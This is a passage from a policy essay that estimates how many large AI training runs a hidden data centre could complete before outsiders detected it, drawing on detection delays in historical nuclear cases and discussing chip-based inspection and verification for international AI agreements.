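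longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ (growth rates of hardware performance, algorithmic efficiency and spending, added together)

Parshall assumes that under an agreement that slowed AI down, yearly growth would be 6, 50 and 3 percent. As continuous rates these add up to 0.49 a year, which gives a limit of about two years. Parshall therefore sets a two-year target for finding hidden sites, which is not a forecast of how long the search would take. Hardware performance now improves 1.37-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold each year, and those two rates alone would cut the limit to less than nine months.

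### Detection delays and training runs

The nuclear cases give a rough idea of whether outsiders could meet such a deadline. Parshall's figures imply that each H100 performs about 790 trillion operations a second:

10^27 operations ÷ (20,000 chips × 63 million seconds) ≈ 790 trillion operations per second per chip

This is 80 percent of the rated speed that Parshall gives, so a real run would probably take longer. The table uses the same speed for runs of different sizes.

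| Size of run | On 20,000 H100s | On 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 7 days | 1.5 days |
| 10^26 operations | 2.4 months | 15 days |
| 10^27 operations | 24 months | 4.8 months |

Wasil and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs of 2024 used about 10^25 operations. *How to Catch a GPU* compares proposed agreements that would ban runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

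The nuclear delays are counted from the start of construction, so the comparison has to include the time needed to build the data centre. Khazna's site at Ajman is due to take about 26 months from the start of work to the end of its first phase. The last two columns show how many runs of 10^27 operations the owner of a hidden site could finish before outsiders identified it, if the site took 24 months to build and identification took as long as it did in each nuclear case.

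| Nuclear case | Delay from start of construction | Time left after building | Runs on 20,000 H100s | Runs on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese silos | 5 months | None | 0 | 0 |
| Yongbyon enrichment hall | 19 months | None | 0 | 0 |
| Natanz | 12–24 months | None | 0 | 0 |
| Al-Kibar | About 6 years | 4 years | 2 | 10 |
| Fordow | Up to 7 years | Up to 5 years | Up to 2 | Up to 12 |
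| Tomsk | 8 years | 6 years | 3 | 15 |

Outsiders would identify the site before it started work if the delay were like the one at Natanz, but years too late if it were like the one at al-Kibar. Building time also matters, because an owner who had the machines running in an existing building within six months would have time for three runs on 100,000 H100s even with a two-year delay.

These figures do not predict how long concealed computation would stay hidden. A site with 100,000 H100s would use about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so it should be much easier to notice than Fordow. But the nuclear delays come only from plants that outsiders eventually identified, so they may understate how long a site can stay hidden.

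Slow detection did less harm in several of the nuclear cases because the plants took a long time to produce anything. Al-Kibar and Fordow, for example, were still unfinished when outsiders identified them. Even a working plant needs time to make enough material for a weapon, though China tested a bomb only nine months after Lanzhou started. Bombing or dismantling an unfinished plant can prevent it from ever producing material. By contrast, a trained model is a file that its owner can copy, so finding the data centre after training would not eliminate the model.

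However, an agreement may need to prevent more than a single training run. Developers also need computing for experiments beforehand and for running the finished model on a large scale, which gives outsiders more time to notice the site. Finding a hidden project after seven years would still be useful if Plan A is right that the project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but it would be far too late if one forbidden model could do serious harm by itself.

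### What an inspection could settle

Inspectors who got inside a suspected data centre could quickly tell whether it held AI chips. Servers are much easier to recognise than the calutrons at Tarmiya, which the first inspectors walked past. A visit could also clear an innocent site, as it did at Kumchang-ri. Finding out what the chips had computed would be harder, because that would require trustworthy records of their activity.

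Mauricio Baker, who also led the 2025 study of the six layers, draws a fairly hopeful lesson from nuclear treaties in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The paper reviews three kinds of agreement: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet arsenals, and test bans. The strongest inspection system for each kind has had no known major failure. The IAEA's older system repeatedly missed undeclared plants, but each time outsiders discovered the weapon programme, or the government gave it up, before it produced a weapon.

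This record is encouraging but thin. The strongest systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and nobody can count the ones that went unnoticed. A system that caught half of all violations would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching three out of three.

Baker concentrates on checks built into AI chips, and recommends that governments prepare by developing ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' data and software. Baker also recommends that they start with a limited system they can expand quickly, much as the IAEA gained wider powers after Iraq. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special monitoring hardware and set up a data centre that both sides trusted to process the results privately.

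War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that each extra assurance may reveal strategically valuable information, while protecting that information leaves doubts that opponents of an agreement can exploit. Iran has made a similar complaint about nuclear inspections. Baker's study notes that nearly all states still agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union also told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. But a data centre's most valuable secrets are the models and code on its machines, and inspectors would ask for much more than its location. Monitoring hardware that protected those secrets could make inspections easier to accept at declared sites, but a hidden site would have to be found before inspectors could install the hardware there.
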